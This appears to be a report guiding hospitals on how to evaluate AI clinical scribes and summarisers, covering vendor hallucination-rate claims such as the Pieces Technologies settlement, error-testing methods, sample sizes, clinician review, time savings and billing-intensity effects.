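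### Applying the same checks to a hallucination rate

The sepsis studies suggest four questions about any accuracy figure. Who defined the outcome? Whose patients did the vendor test the product on? How did the vendor count the results? Has anyone tested the product at this hospital? These questions also apply to documentation tools, and the case of Pieces Technologies shows why a hospital should ask them before it signs a contract.

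Pieces, a company in the Dallas area, sold software that reads hospital patients' records (level 3 access) and drafts summaries of them. In August 2023 the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It later advertised a lower rate, fewer than 1 per 100,000.

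The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, according to the office's 2024 press release on the settlement. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to the software in real time.

Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It denied wrongdoing and said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The press release gives no corrected rate, so the case doesn't establish how often the software made things up, but it does show that hospitals had been relying on a figure whose meaning was in dispute.

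Pieces wrote its own classification of hallucinations by severity and pointed out that no industry-wide standard existed, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. That is a fair defence, but the company still decided which errors to leave out of its headline figure. The scribe company Abridge has published its own guidelines, which rate how well the transcript supports each claim in a note and how serious any unsupported claim is. Vendors can reasonably classify errors differently, so their error rates aren't comparable.

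If the tool invented "No history of stomach ulcer" in a knee clinic note, the error could look like routine filler and count as minor. A doctor would probably call it severe if the patient was taking ibuprofen and had black stools. Leaving the stools out of the note would not affect the hallucination rate, which excludes omissions.

The million summaries covered more than 72,000 patients in specialties from paediatrics to organ transplantation, but Pieces announced one overall rate, and the software could do badly on some wards even if that rate is good. Results for version 2 of Epic's model differed considerably even among four large health systems. A buyer should ask for separate results by hospital and specialty, and look for the ones most like its own.

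A vendor's reported hallucination rate depends on what the vendor counts. Suppose reviewers read 100 summaries with 20 statements each and find ten hallucinations, one of them severe, spread over eight summaries. The vendor could truthfully report that 8% of summaries contain a hallucination, that 0.5% of statements are hallucinations, or that 0.05% of statements are severe hallucinations.

The scribe company Tortus reports in *Hardening The Shell* that it raised the share of notes without hallucinations from 34% to 86%. This looks far worse than 1 per 100,000, possibly only because counting by note is stricter. Tortus also says its software removes 93% of detected hallucinations, a figure that excludes undetected ones.

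It also matters whether a rate is written as a decimal or a percentage. Pieces' 2023 announcement gave its rate as both "<.001" and less than 0.1%, which are the same number. Its later figure of 0.001% looks similar to "<.001" but is a hundred times lower.

The buyer should also ask who looked for the errors. By September 2024 Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, and at a rate of 1 per 100,000, no more than about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. Confirming that would require checking a very large number of summaries against patients' records. In the 2023 announcement, an executive at a Houston hospital supported the software by citing the low percentage of edits by clinicians. That measure has the same weakness as Epic's count of edits to its scribe's drafts.

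Local validation, which tests a tool on a hospital's own patients and systems, can't realistically confirm a severe hallucination rate as low as 1 per 100,000 summaries. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, this would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

A small test can still show that the claim is wrong. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000, a hospital that checked 300 summaries would have about a 0.3% chance of finding a severe hallucination. If it found one, either it had been very unlucky or the vendor's figure did not describe the errors the hospital cares about. The hospital can run this test silently, as Tufts did with the sepsis model, so that no draft reaches a patient's record unchecked.

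The Texas settlement requires Pieces to disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, and to tell customers about the known limits and risks of its products. The agreement binds one company for five years, but any hospital can ask for the same information and put the definitions in its contract. It should do this before relying on a guarantee like the one Pieces offered, or the vendor may decide whether an error counts as a breach. The hospital should also search for a product's earlier names. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025 and used its technology in a product called SmarterNotes, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*. A buyer who looked up only the new name could miss the settlement.

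## Testing the notes for errors

To test a documentation tool, a hospital compares the tool's drafts with what people said in the consultation, or with the record the tool worked from, and counts the differences. The hospital first has to decide which consultations to use, what to check the drafts against, which differences count as errors and how to grade them. These decisions can change the result as much as the choice of product.

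For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute the important ones. Nearly a third of the notes (31.3%) had at least one confirmed error. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors in one sample, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another. The lead author works at Composo, an AI evaluation company, so he has some interest in showing that scribes need checking, but the team published every finding and prompt.

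### Choosing the consultations

The error rate in that study varied widely with the source of the consultations. Confirmed errors appeared in 43% of notes from consultations between real British clinicians and actors playing patients, 28% of notes from a US collection of consultations, and only 18% of notes from scripts that the researchers wrote and filled with deliberate traps. Scripted conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so a hospital that tests only on its own scripts is likely to underestimate its error rate.

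Real consultations from the hospital's own clinics, recorded with patients' permission, give the best estimate of how often errors happen. Scripts are still useful for rare and dangerous situations, because the hospital knows the right answer and can give every vendor the same case. Fox and colleagues found several situations worth scripting:

- A telephone consultation. Two of the three products described a physical examination that could not have happened.
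- A change of mind. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately replaced it with a wrist brace, but some notes recorded the splint as applied.
- A choice of treatments. One scribe listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had only offered a choice between them.
- An inaudible answer. A patient with chest pain answered the allergy question too quietly to hear, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

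The hospital should also test the product with the EHR connection it will use. None of the three scribes had access to a patient record, and some invented patients' names, sexes or dates. Excluding these inventions lowered the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

### Checking against the recording

Reviewers need the recording because the clinician may not remember what the note leaves out. If the doctor in the knee clinic didn't register the remark about black stools, they would rate a draft without it as complete.

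The clinician's own note is a poor reference too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public test collections with their transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, with an average of 10.7 differences in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. A concise note can reasonably leave things out, so not all of these were mistakes. But a hospital that used such notes as the answer key would sometimes count a scribe's correct output as an error.

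The scribe's own transcript is also an unreliable reference, because a drug name that the software misheard will be wrong in both the transcript and the note. If the product deletes its audio, the hospital has to make a separate recording.

Reviewers should also separate facts that the model left out from facts that nobody said aloud, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) does. A hospital can fix the unspoken facts by training clinicians to say what they see and feel during an exam, but the vendor is responsible for fixing the model's omissions.

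### Classifying and grading the errors

Reviewers can sort most errors into omissions, hallucinations and wrong facts, such as a changed dose. In one note that Fox and colleagues checked, the scribe recorded half the dose the clinician had advised, which was up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day.

Published studies differ on which category of error is most common. Arko, Hudelson and Kumar compared notes from four scribes with the transcripts and found that omissions made up 71% of the errors. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in several other audits, but only 23% in *One note in three*, where wrong facts and additions were both more common.

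Differences in reviewers' standards could explain a gap this large. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they re-reviewed had an error. Omissions depend especially on judgement, since a reviewer has to decide what belonged in the note. A hospital should therefore write its rules for counting errors before anyone sees a draft and apply them to every product. It should not compare its own error rate with one from another study.

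In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), a study by the scribe company Tortus, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts. These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations.

The University of California, Davis, rated the severity of errors from 0 to 5, based on the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. Its doctors gave a 2 to a note that recorded an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram. They gave a 4 to one that had a mistaken instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, and a 5 to one that had a mistaken instruction to stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

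People and models grade severity inconsistently without written definitions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two AI models that graded the same details without a rubric had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, the kappa was 0.66, though that comparison used a different pair of models and more cases.

Reviewers should not know which product wrote a note, or whether a person did. The hospital can remove logos and put all the notes in one format. Two clinicians should review each note separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They should read whole notes, including clean ones, rather than a list of suspected errors. When Fox and colleagues showed clinicians 46 suspected errors, the clinicians accepted 45 of them, including 13 that the AI panel had rejected. Either nearly all the suspected errors were real or people tend to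 agree with a flag, and the study doesn't show which.

AI checkers can reduce the work, mainly for errors that are visible in the text. Fox and colleagues gave eight checker designs pairs of notes that differed by one error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when it had an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. A method that first listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note did better. However, it found only 37% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6% of clean ones, so for now people have to look for omissions.

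### Eleven scribes against human note takers

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, published the largest comparison of products on the same cases in April 2026. Researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits with trained actors. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from the recordings, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, using a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). It rates ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 50.

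Humans scored higher than AI scribes in every case. The scores below come from a news report reposted on the blog Awesome Capital, *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026).

| Case | Difficulty in the recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
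| Pharmacy visit | Patient's accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 (not significant) |
| New patient | Both speakers' accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 (not significant) |

HealthDay (2026) reported that AI notes scored lower on all ten qualities. The largest gaps, each more than one point out of five, were in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

The study used only one recording for each difficulty, so it can't show how much of the 23.5-point gap was due to the noise. Contract terms stopped the researchers from interpreting results for specific vendors, so a hospital can't use the study to choose a product. The humans also worked without the time pressure of a real clinic. In Federal Practitioner, Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, noted that the study did not test clinician-edited drafts, which are what patients' records would contain.

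The scoring scale also measures readability better than safety. Accuracy is one of ten qualities scored, so an otherwise excellent note with the wrong dose could lose very few points. Raters may also disagree. In a 2017 study that Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes on the PDQI-9 had a correlation of only 0.07.

A smaller study had the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments, one written by the scribe and one by the clinician in the usual way. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe did better on thoroughness and organisation and slightly worse on accuracy. The sample is small, but the two studies could both be right if scribes write better notes than a busy clinician and worse notes than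 an unhurried one. A hospital can check this by mixing its clinicians' ordinary notes into the blinded set.

Physicians' notes also contain hallucinations. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study by an AI scribe vendor's staff, raters found them in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits.

### What doctors found in their own drafts

The pilot at the University of California, Davis, used real patients. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe how 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits:

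| Problem | Share of the 356 drafts |
|---|---|
| Omission | 18% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Real information included by accident or credited to the wrong person | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |
| Any error with a severity of 4 or 5 | 5.3% (19 drafts) |

The 5.3% figure comes from the published version. Taylor and colleagues' preprint gave 2.5%, which the published tables list as the share for hallucinations alone. A vendor that quotes 2.5% may just be using the preprint.

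The physicians had no recording to check against, and half of the ratings came at least 3.9 hours after the visit. They could report only the omissions they remembered, so the true omission rate was probably above 18%. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes the project had asked for. But the survey took a median of only 38 seconds per note, so a hospital could run it alongside a smaller, more careful test with recordings.

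The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. These figures are as hard to interpret as Epic's edit counts, because 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problem and a doctor may edit a note heavily just to suit their taste in wording.

### How many notes to check

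Suppose 18% of a product's notes contain an omission. Each test note then has an 82% chance of containing none, and the chance that two notes both contain none is 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%. A test like Ontario's, with two recordings per vendor, would usually find no omissions in this product's notes, even if the reviewers were perfect.

The table shows the chance that a test finds no errors in any note, for three true error rates: the omission rate and the serious-error rate from the Davis pilot, and a lower rate of 1%.

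| Notes checked | 18% have the error | 5.3% have the error | 1% have the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 14% | 58% | 90% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 7% | 61% |
| 300 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

As the last row shows, a hospital that finds no serious errors in 300 notes can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of notes. A hospital that writes 200,000 notes a year could pass this test and still get almost 2,000 drafts a year with a serious error.

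The calculation assumes that the notes are independent, but notes by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05 and ten doctors supply 30 notes each, the 300 notes give about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.05), or 122, independent ones. The upper limit then rises to about 2.5%. Collecting a few notes from each of many doctors is better than collecting many notes from a few.

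Ranking two similar products takes even more notes. If one product has omissions in 18% of its notes and the other in 12%, a hospital would need about 550 notes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if it ran the same recordings through both. Checking a 12-minute consultation might take a reviewer 20 minutes, so 300 notes would take 100 hours, or 200 if two reviewers checked every note. Most hospitals have time to do this for one or two finalists and should use a smaller set of hard cases to eliminate the rest.

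### Discharge and chart summaries

When a tool drafts from the patient's record, reviewers have to check the draft against everything the tool could have read, which takes much longer than playing a recording. They can save time if, before seeing the draft, they list the facts that a safe summary must contain, such as that the ward stopped a blood thinner. This also keeps them from assuming that a fluent summary is complete.

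Early results were poor. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Only 33% had no errors, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% omitted something clinically relevant. Most errors were minor, and only three had the potential for permanent harm or worse. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The locations of the errors may still help reviewers decide where to look. Hallucinations were most common in the plan, while omissions were concentrated in the examination findings and the patient's account of the problem.

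More recent results are better. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that AI drafts made from the EHR reduced safety risks compared with summaries written by rushed doctors. At a South Korean hospital, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without an AI assistant. The assisted notes scored higher for completeness (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20), according to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

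Evidence on chart summaries is more mixed. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, raters preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries. One summary stated that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening. According to the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. The repeat blood test had not yet happened. The drug and the change were correct, so a reviewer who checked only those would have missed the invented reason.

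A tool may also not read the whole chart. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study in which doctors found generative AI built into an EHR easy to use, although it ignored the vast majority of the patient's record. A hospital can test for this by placing an important fact in an old letter in a simulated chart and checking whether the summary includes it.

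### Accents, interpreters and speech disorders

Error rates can differ between groups of patients, as they can between wards. In the VHA study, the gap between human and AI notes was smallest in the two cases with accented speech, which is mildly encouraging. But with only three human notes per case, a gap could be real without being statistically significant. The study also used only a few speakers, and it compared AI scribes with people listening to the same accent, so it can't show whether a scribe does worse with accented patients than with others.

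There seems to be very little direct evidence on how scribes handle interpreted consultations. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test of six products in Canada, reports that side conversations and multiple speakers affected the quality of the notes. An interpreted consultation has at least three speakers, and most statements are made twice, once in each language. If the interpreter's version differs from what the patient said, the scribe may record either. Reviewers of these notes need to understand both languages, because otherwise they can only check the notes against the interpreter's words.

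Direct evidence on patients with speech disorders, for example after a stroke, is at least as scarce, so a hospital that treats many such patients will have to produce its own. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* describes an approach the hospital could follow in the early stages, which used role-plays and mock consultations and adapted the PDQI-9 to bilingual speech before testing in routine care.

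A random sample will contain too few patients from small groups, such as those who use an interpreter. If 5% of a hospital's patients use an interpreter, a sample of 300 notes will include about 15 of theirs. Even if all 15 notes have no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors in this group could be as high as 18%. The hospital should collect extra notes from such groups and report each group's results separately. If it can't collect enough, it can leave the scribe off for those consultations until it can.

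### What clinician review catches

An error in a draft matters to later clinicians only if it survives clinician review. The arithmetic is simple:

errors left = errors made × share missed

The share missed is harder to find out than the number made. The most direct measurement comes from a trial in a children's emergency department, which Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, described in October. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that staff assembled from templates or that a language model drafted, and analysed 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, with very uneven results:

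| Error in the drafts | Made | Removed by doctors | Left | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 | 73% |

A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easy to miss because it looks like ordinary medical language. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a heart valve problem. The doctors changed 83% of the drafts but still missed most errors of this type, so a high editing rate does not prove that doctors checked the notes carefully.

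The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. By the rule of three, though, finding no such discrepancies in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a serious-error rate of up to about 5%. The trial also took place in only one department and found few errors of each type.

At the Davis pilot's rate, 53 of every 1,000 drafts would contain a serious error. If doctors missed 18% of those errors, about 10 would reach the record, and if they missed 73%, about 39 would. A product that makes fewer errors can still leave more of them in the record. If one scribe makes 40 serious errors per 1,000 notes and doctors miss 20% of them, 8 stay in the record. If another makes 20 and doctors miss 60%, 12 stay.

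Something like this could happen as products improve. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported checking about 70% of their AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had already seen errors checked more. The survey can't rule out that experienced users are skipping only the passages they know to be reliable.

Other evidence on human review is more favourable. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology, cites a study of speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, so reviewers missed roughly an eighth. But misheard words in dictated text may be easier to notice than plausible inventions. In simulations covered by the same paper, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, and few doctors have that long between patients.

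According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, physicians who reviewed notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other errors. This casts doubt on many researchers' expectation that omissions are the hardest errors to catch. However, physicians may read more attentively in an experiment than at the end of a clinic, and it matters whether they have just had the conversation the note describes.

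Editing can also remove good material. JUCM reported that in the South Korean study, the AI drafts scored 4.34 for completeness before the physicians edited them and 4.23 afterwards. The equation therefore also needs a term for problems the reviewer introduces.

A hospital can measure all of this during its test if it keeps the recording, the untouched draft and the signed note for each consultation. Reviewers mark the errors in the draft, check which remain in the signed note, and look for new ones. Clinicians who know about the test will probably read more carefully than usual, so the result is likely to be a best case. Collecting some of the notes at the end of long clinics would make the test more realistic.

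## Measuring time saved and money spent

Vendors first sold scribes as a way to save doctors time and now also sell them as a way to raise revenue, according to Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026). A hospital needs different evidence for each promise. Saved minutes are worth money only if someone uses them, and extra revenue comes from insurers, employers, taxpayers or patients.

### Randomised trials of time and burnout

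EHRs log how long each clinician spends writing notes, so researchers can measure time without relying on clinicians' memory. Studies still need a control group, because note-writing time can fall for reasons other than the tool. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, median EHR time per appointment fell by 2.0 minutes among clinicians who piloted a scribe, but it fell by 0.4 minutes among those who didn't.

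*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those assigned to DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

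The Nabla result looks more modest in seconds. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that average writing time fell by 41 seconds per note with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, a difference of about 23 seconds. At that rate, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes a day.

The trial doesn't show that Nabla is better than DAX, because their plausible results overlap widely. Nabla's ranged from a 1.8% to a 17.2% saving, and DAX's from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% loss. Physicians used each scribe in only about a third of their visits, which dilutes the averages. Both groups reported about 7% less burnout than the control group, but they knew they had been given a scribe, which can influence survey answers.

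The University of Wisconsin ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which every participant eventually gets the tool, at a randomly assigned time. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 clinicians started using Abridge's scribe in waves of 22, 21 and 23, with those still waiting as the control group. Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes with the scribe, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Their score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale, while professional fulfilment rose too little to matter.

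UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, reports a saving of 30 minutes a day in documentation time. That matches the trial's figure for after-hours work, which is much less reliable than its figure for time spent on notes. When Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of observations, the after-hours saving fell from 0.50 to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes barely changed when they removed outliers.

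Wisconsin's larger saving probably reflects heavier use. Its clinicians had to be willing to use the tool, and they wrote a median of 71% of their notes with it. A third randomised trial, a crossover study of two scribes, also found less burnout and less time spent on notes, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*. However, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis of the wider literature, rates the evidence for time savings as low certainty, and its range of plausible effects includes an increase in documentation time.

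### The largest study and its unit

The biggest study so far, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025, and compared changes in adopters' time with changes for colleagues who had no scribe.

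Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. Some of the time saved on notes may have gone to other EHR work, such as answering patients' messages. After-hours work did not change significantly. Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week.

Secondary reports often get the units wrong. Mass General Brigham, one of the five systems, called the time savings "daily" in its press release *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, and Healthcare Dive reported them as minutes each day. That is correct only for days with eight booked patient hours, and many academic clinicians have few of those. A clinician with 16 booked hours a week would save about 32 minutes a week on documentation, not the 80 that "16 minutes a day" suggests over a five-day week. The Medical Republic's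 *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* gives the extra visits as 0.49 per eight-hour day instead of 0.49 per week. A finance department using this figure could overestimate the extra visits fivefold.

The time saved varied widely by specialty and by how often clinicians used the scribe. Documentation time fell by 26.9 minutes per eight patient hours in primary care but by only 7.0 in surgical specialties. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes and saw one more patient a week, but only 32% of adopters used it that often.

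Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The estimates are most reliable for the first five months. But Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone with access as an adopter, including people who hardly used the tool, so regular users probably gain more than the average.

### Weaker evaluations, and the NHS review

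Clinicians tend to overestimate the time they save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in one medical group where most clinicians reported saving hours of after-clinic EHR work a week. Logs showed that even frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Burnout did not change. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) includes editing data on every note from a European health system, but its evidence on time came from 177 clinicians' own estimates. The research team included staff from Tandem Health, a scribe company.

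Large totals can also mislead, because the saving per use may be small. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* reports that The Permanente Medical Group in California saved 15,000 hours over 2.5 million uses of a scribe. That is about 22 seconds per use, almost the same as in the UCLA trial.

At the rate Rotenstein and colleagues found for primary care, a doctor with 40 booked hours would save about two and a quarter hours a week, well short of the five to seven hours that Ontario's procurement minister cited. Simulations can produce savings large enough to support claims like the minister's. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians spent 69.1% less time on documentation with a scribe than without one, but the visits were simulated and were not significantly shorter overall.

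Some of the most striking reductions in burnout come from evaluations with no control group. One US project across several health systems reported that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians who volunteer for a pilot when they are unusually busy may feel better a month later whatever software they use.

The first phase of the NHS evaluation reviewed published studies and the market, so it had no control group. Shand and Morris report that few of the studies examined what clinicians did with the time they saved, and only a handful assessed costs. They argue that without planning, saved time tends to become breathing space, which is valuable but does not create appointments or free up money. The next phase will study several NHS sites and cover the economics.

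### How a fuller note raises the bill

American insurers pay for most care by code. An office visit with an established patient has five billing levels, and since 2021 the level has depended mainly on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. For a hospital stay, the insurer usually pays a set price based on the patient's diagnosis group, and a recorded complication can move the patient into a more expensive group. Coding intensity is the share of visits billed at higher-paid levels or with more diagnoses.

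A scribe can raise a visit's billing level without anyone being dishonest. For example, a doctor in a knee clinic might also discuss the patient's blood pressure tablets. The doctor's old two-line note would have left this out, but the scribe records it, so the visit may qualify for a higher level even though the patient's care is the same.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had publicly announced using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

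This is weak evidence about scribes. Trilliant Health did not compare the six systems with systems that lacked scribes, its study period began years before most hospitals had them, and the billing rules changed during that period. Its earlier research found that the share of level 4 visits in physician offices rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase at the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

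The insurers' evidence concerns hospital stays. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. They looked closely at anaemia after childbirth, a diagnosis that raises the hospital's payment. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about $22 million in extra spending to this diagnosis code.

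Wennberg and colleagues linked the rise to AI only by its timing, and did not compare hospitals that used AI tools with hospitals that didn't. Even if AI caused the rise, the scribe may not have been responsible. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says that such secondary diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). That suggests the cause is more likely to be software that searches charts for billable conditions than software that records conversations. A hospital buying both should evaluate them separately.

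The association's estimates of the total cost have varied. In March, its data analytics partner attributed $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years to AI-enabled coding, according to HFMA (2026), the healthcare finance managers' association. A September analysis put the cost at $942 million through 2025, according to *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026). The two analyses cover different periods, so the lower figure doesn't show that the problem is shrinking. In July, GAO still described the effect on overall spending as uncertain and noted that errors in these tools can lead to underpayment as well as overpayment.

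Estimates of revenue per clinician also vary greatly. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that physicians with scribes billed more relative value units, the measure of work that determines a doctor's payment. The increase was worth $3,044 a year per physician, according to Axios. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a much higher figure from one health system that used the Suki scribe.

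| Source of the estimate | Extra revenue per clinician per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues, five systems | About $2,000 | Uses Medicare rates, which are often lower than private insurers' |
| UCSF, one system | $3,044 | Early adopters who volunteered |
| Suki customer, one system | About $12,000 | Comes from a report on returns from Suki's own product |
| Unnamed scribe vendor, cited by Wennberg and colleagues | $13,000 | A marketing claim |

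A hospital that budgets from a vendor's figure could be expecting about six times what the largest independent study found. The UCSF researchers couldn't tell whether their physicians had provided more services or billed the same ones at higher levels, a question on which hospitals and insurers disagree.

### Better records or inflated bills

Trilliant Health thinks the most likely explanation is that doctors used to underbill, because their notes were incomplete or they feared accusations of fraud. The Wisconsin trial partly supports this. Professional coders scored how well the billed diagnoses matched the documentation in 6,110 notes, and the scribe's notes averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes that people wrote. But the scores don't measure whether the notes were accurate, so a diagnosis could match its note and still be wrong.

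Hospitals add that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) cites an ageing population, changes in coding rules and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics. It also accuses insurers of hypocrisy for describing their members as sicker when that raises their own payments from the government. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that companies that make billing tools blame the billing system instead of AI.

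An older, sicker population would explain a gradual rise everywhere better than it explains a tripling of one diagnosis at certain hospitals. Those hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so part of the increase may have been catching up on missed cases, but that doesn't explain why they then went well past the others. The strongest evidence of inflated billing is an audit by one Blue Cross insurer at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen sharply. It found that fewer than 20% of the maternity cases met the clinical criteria for this kind of anaemia. However, the insurer ran the audit itself and picked an extreme case.

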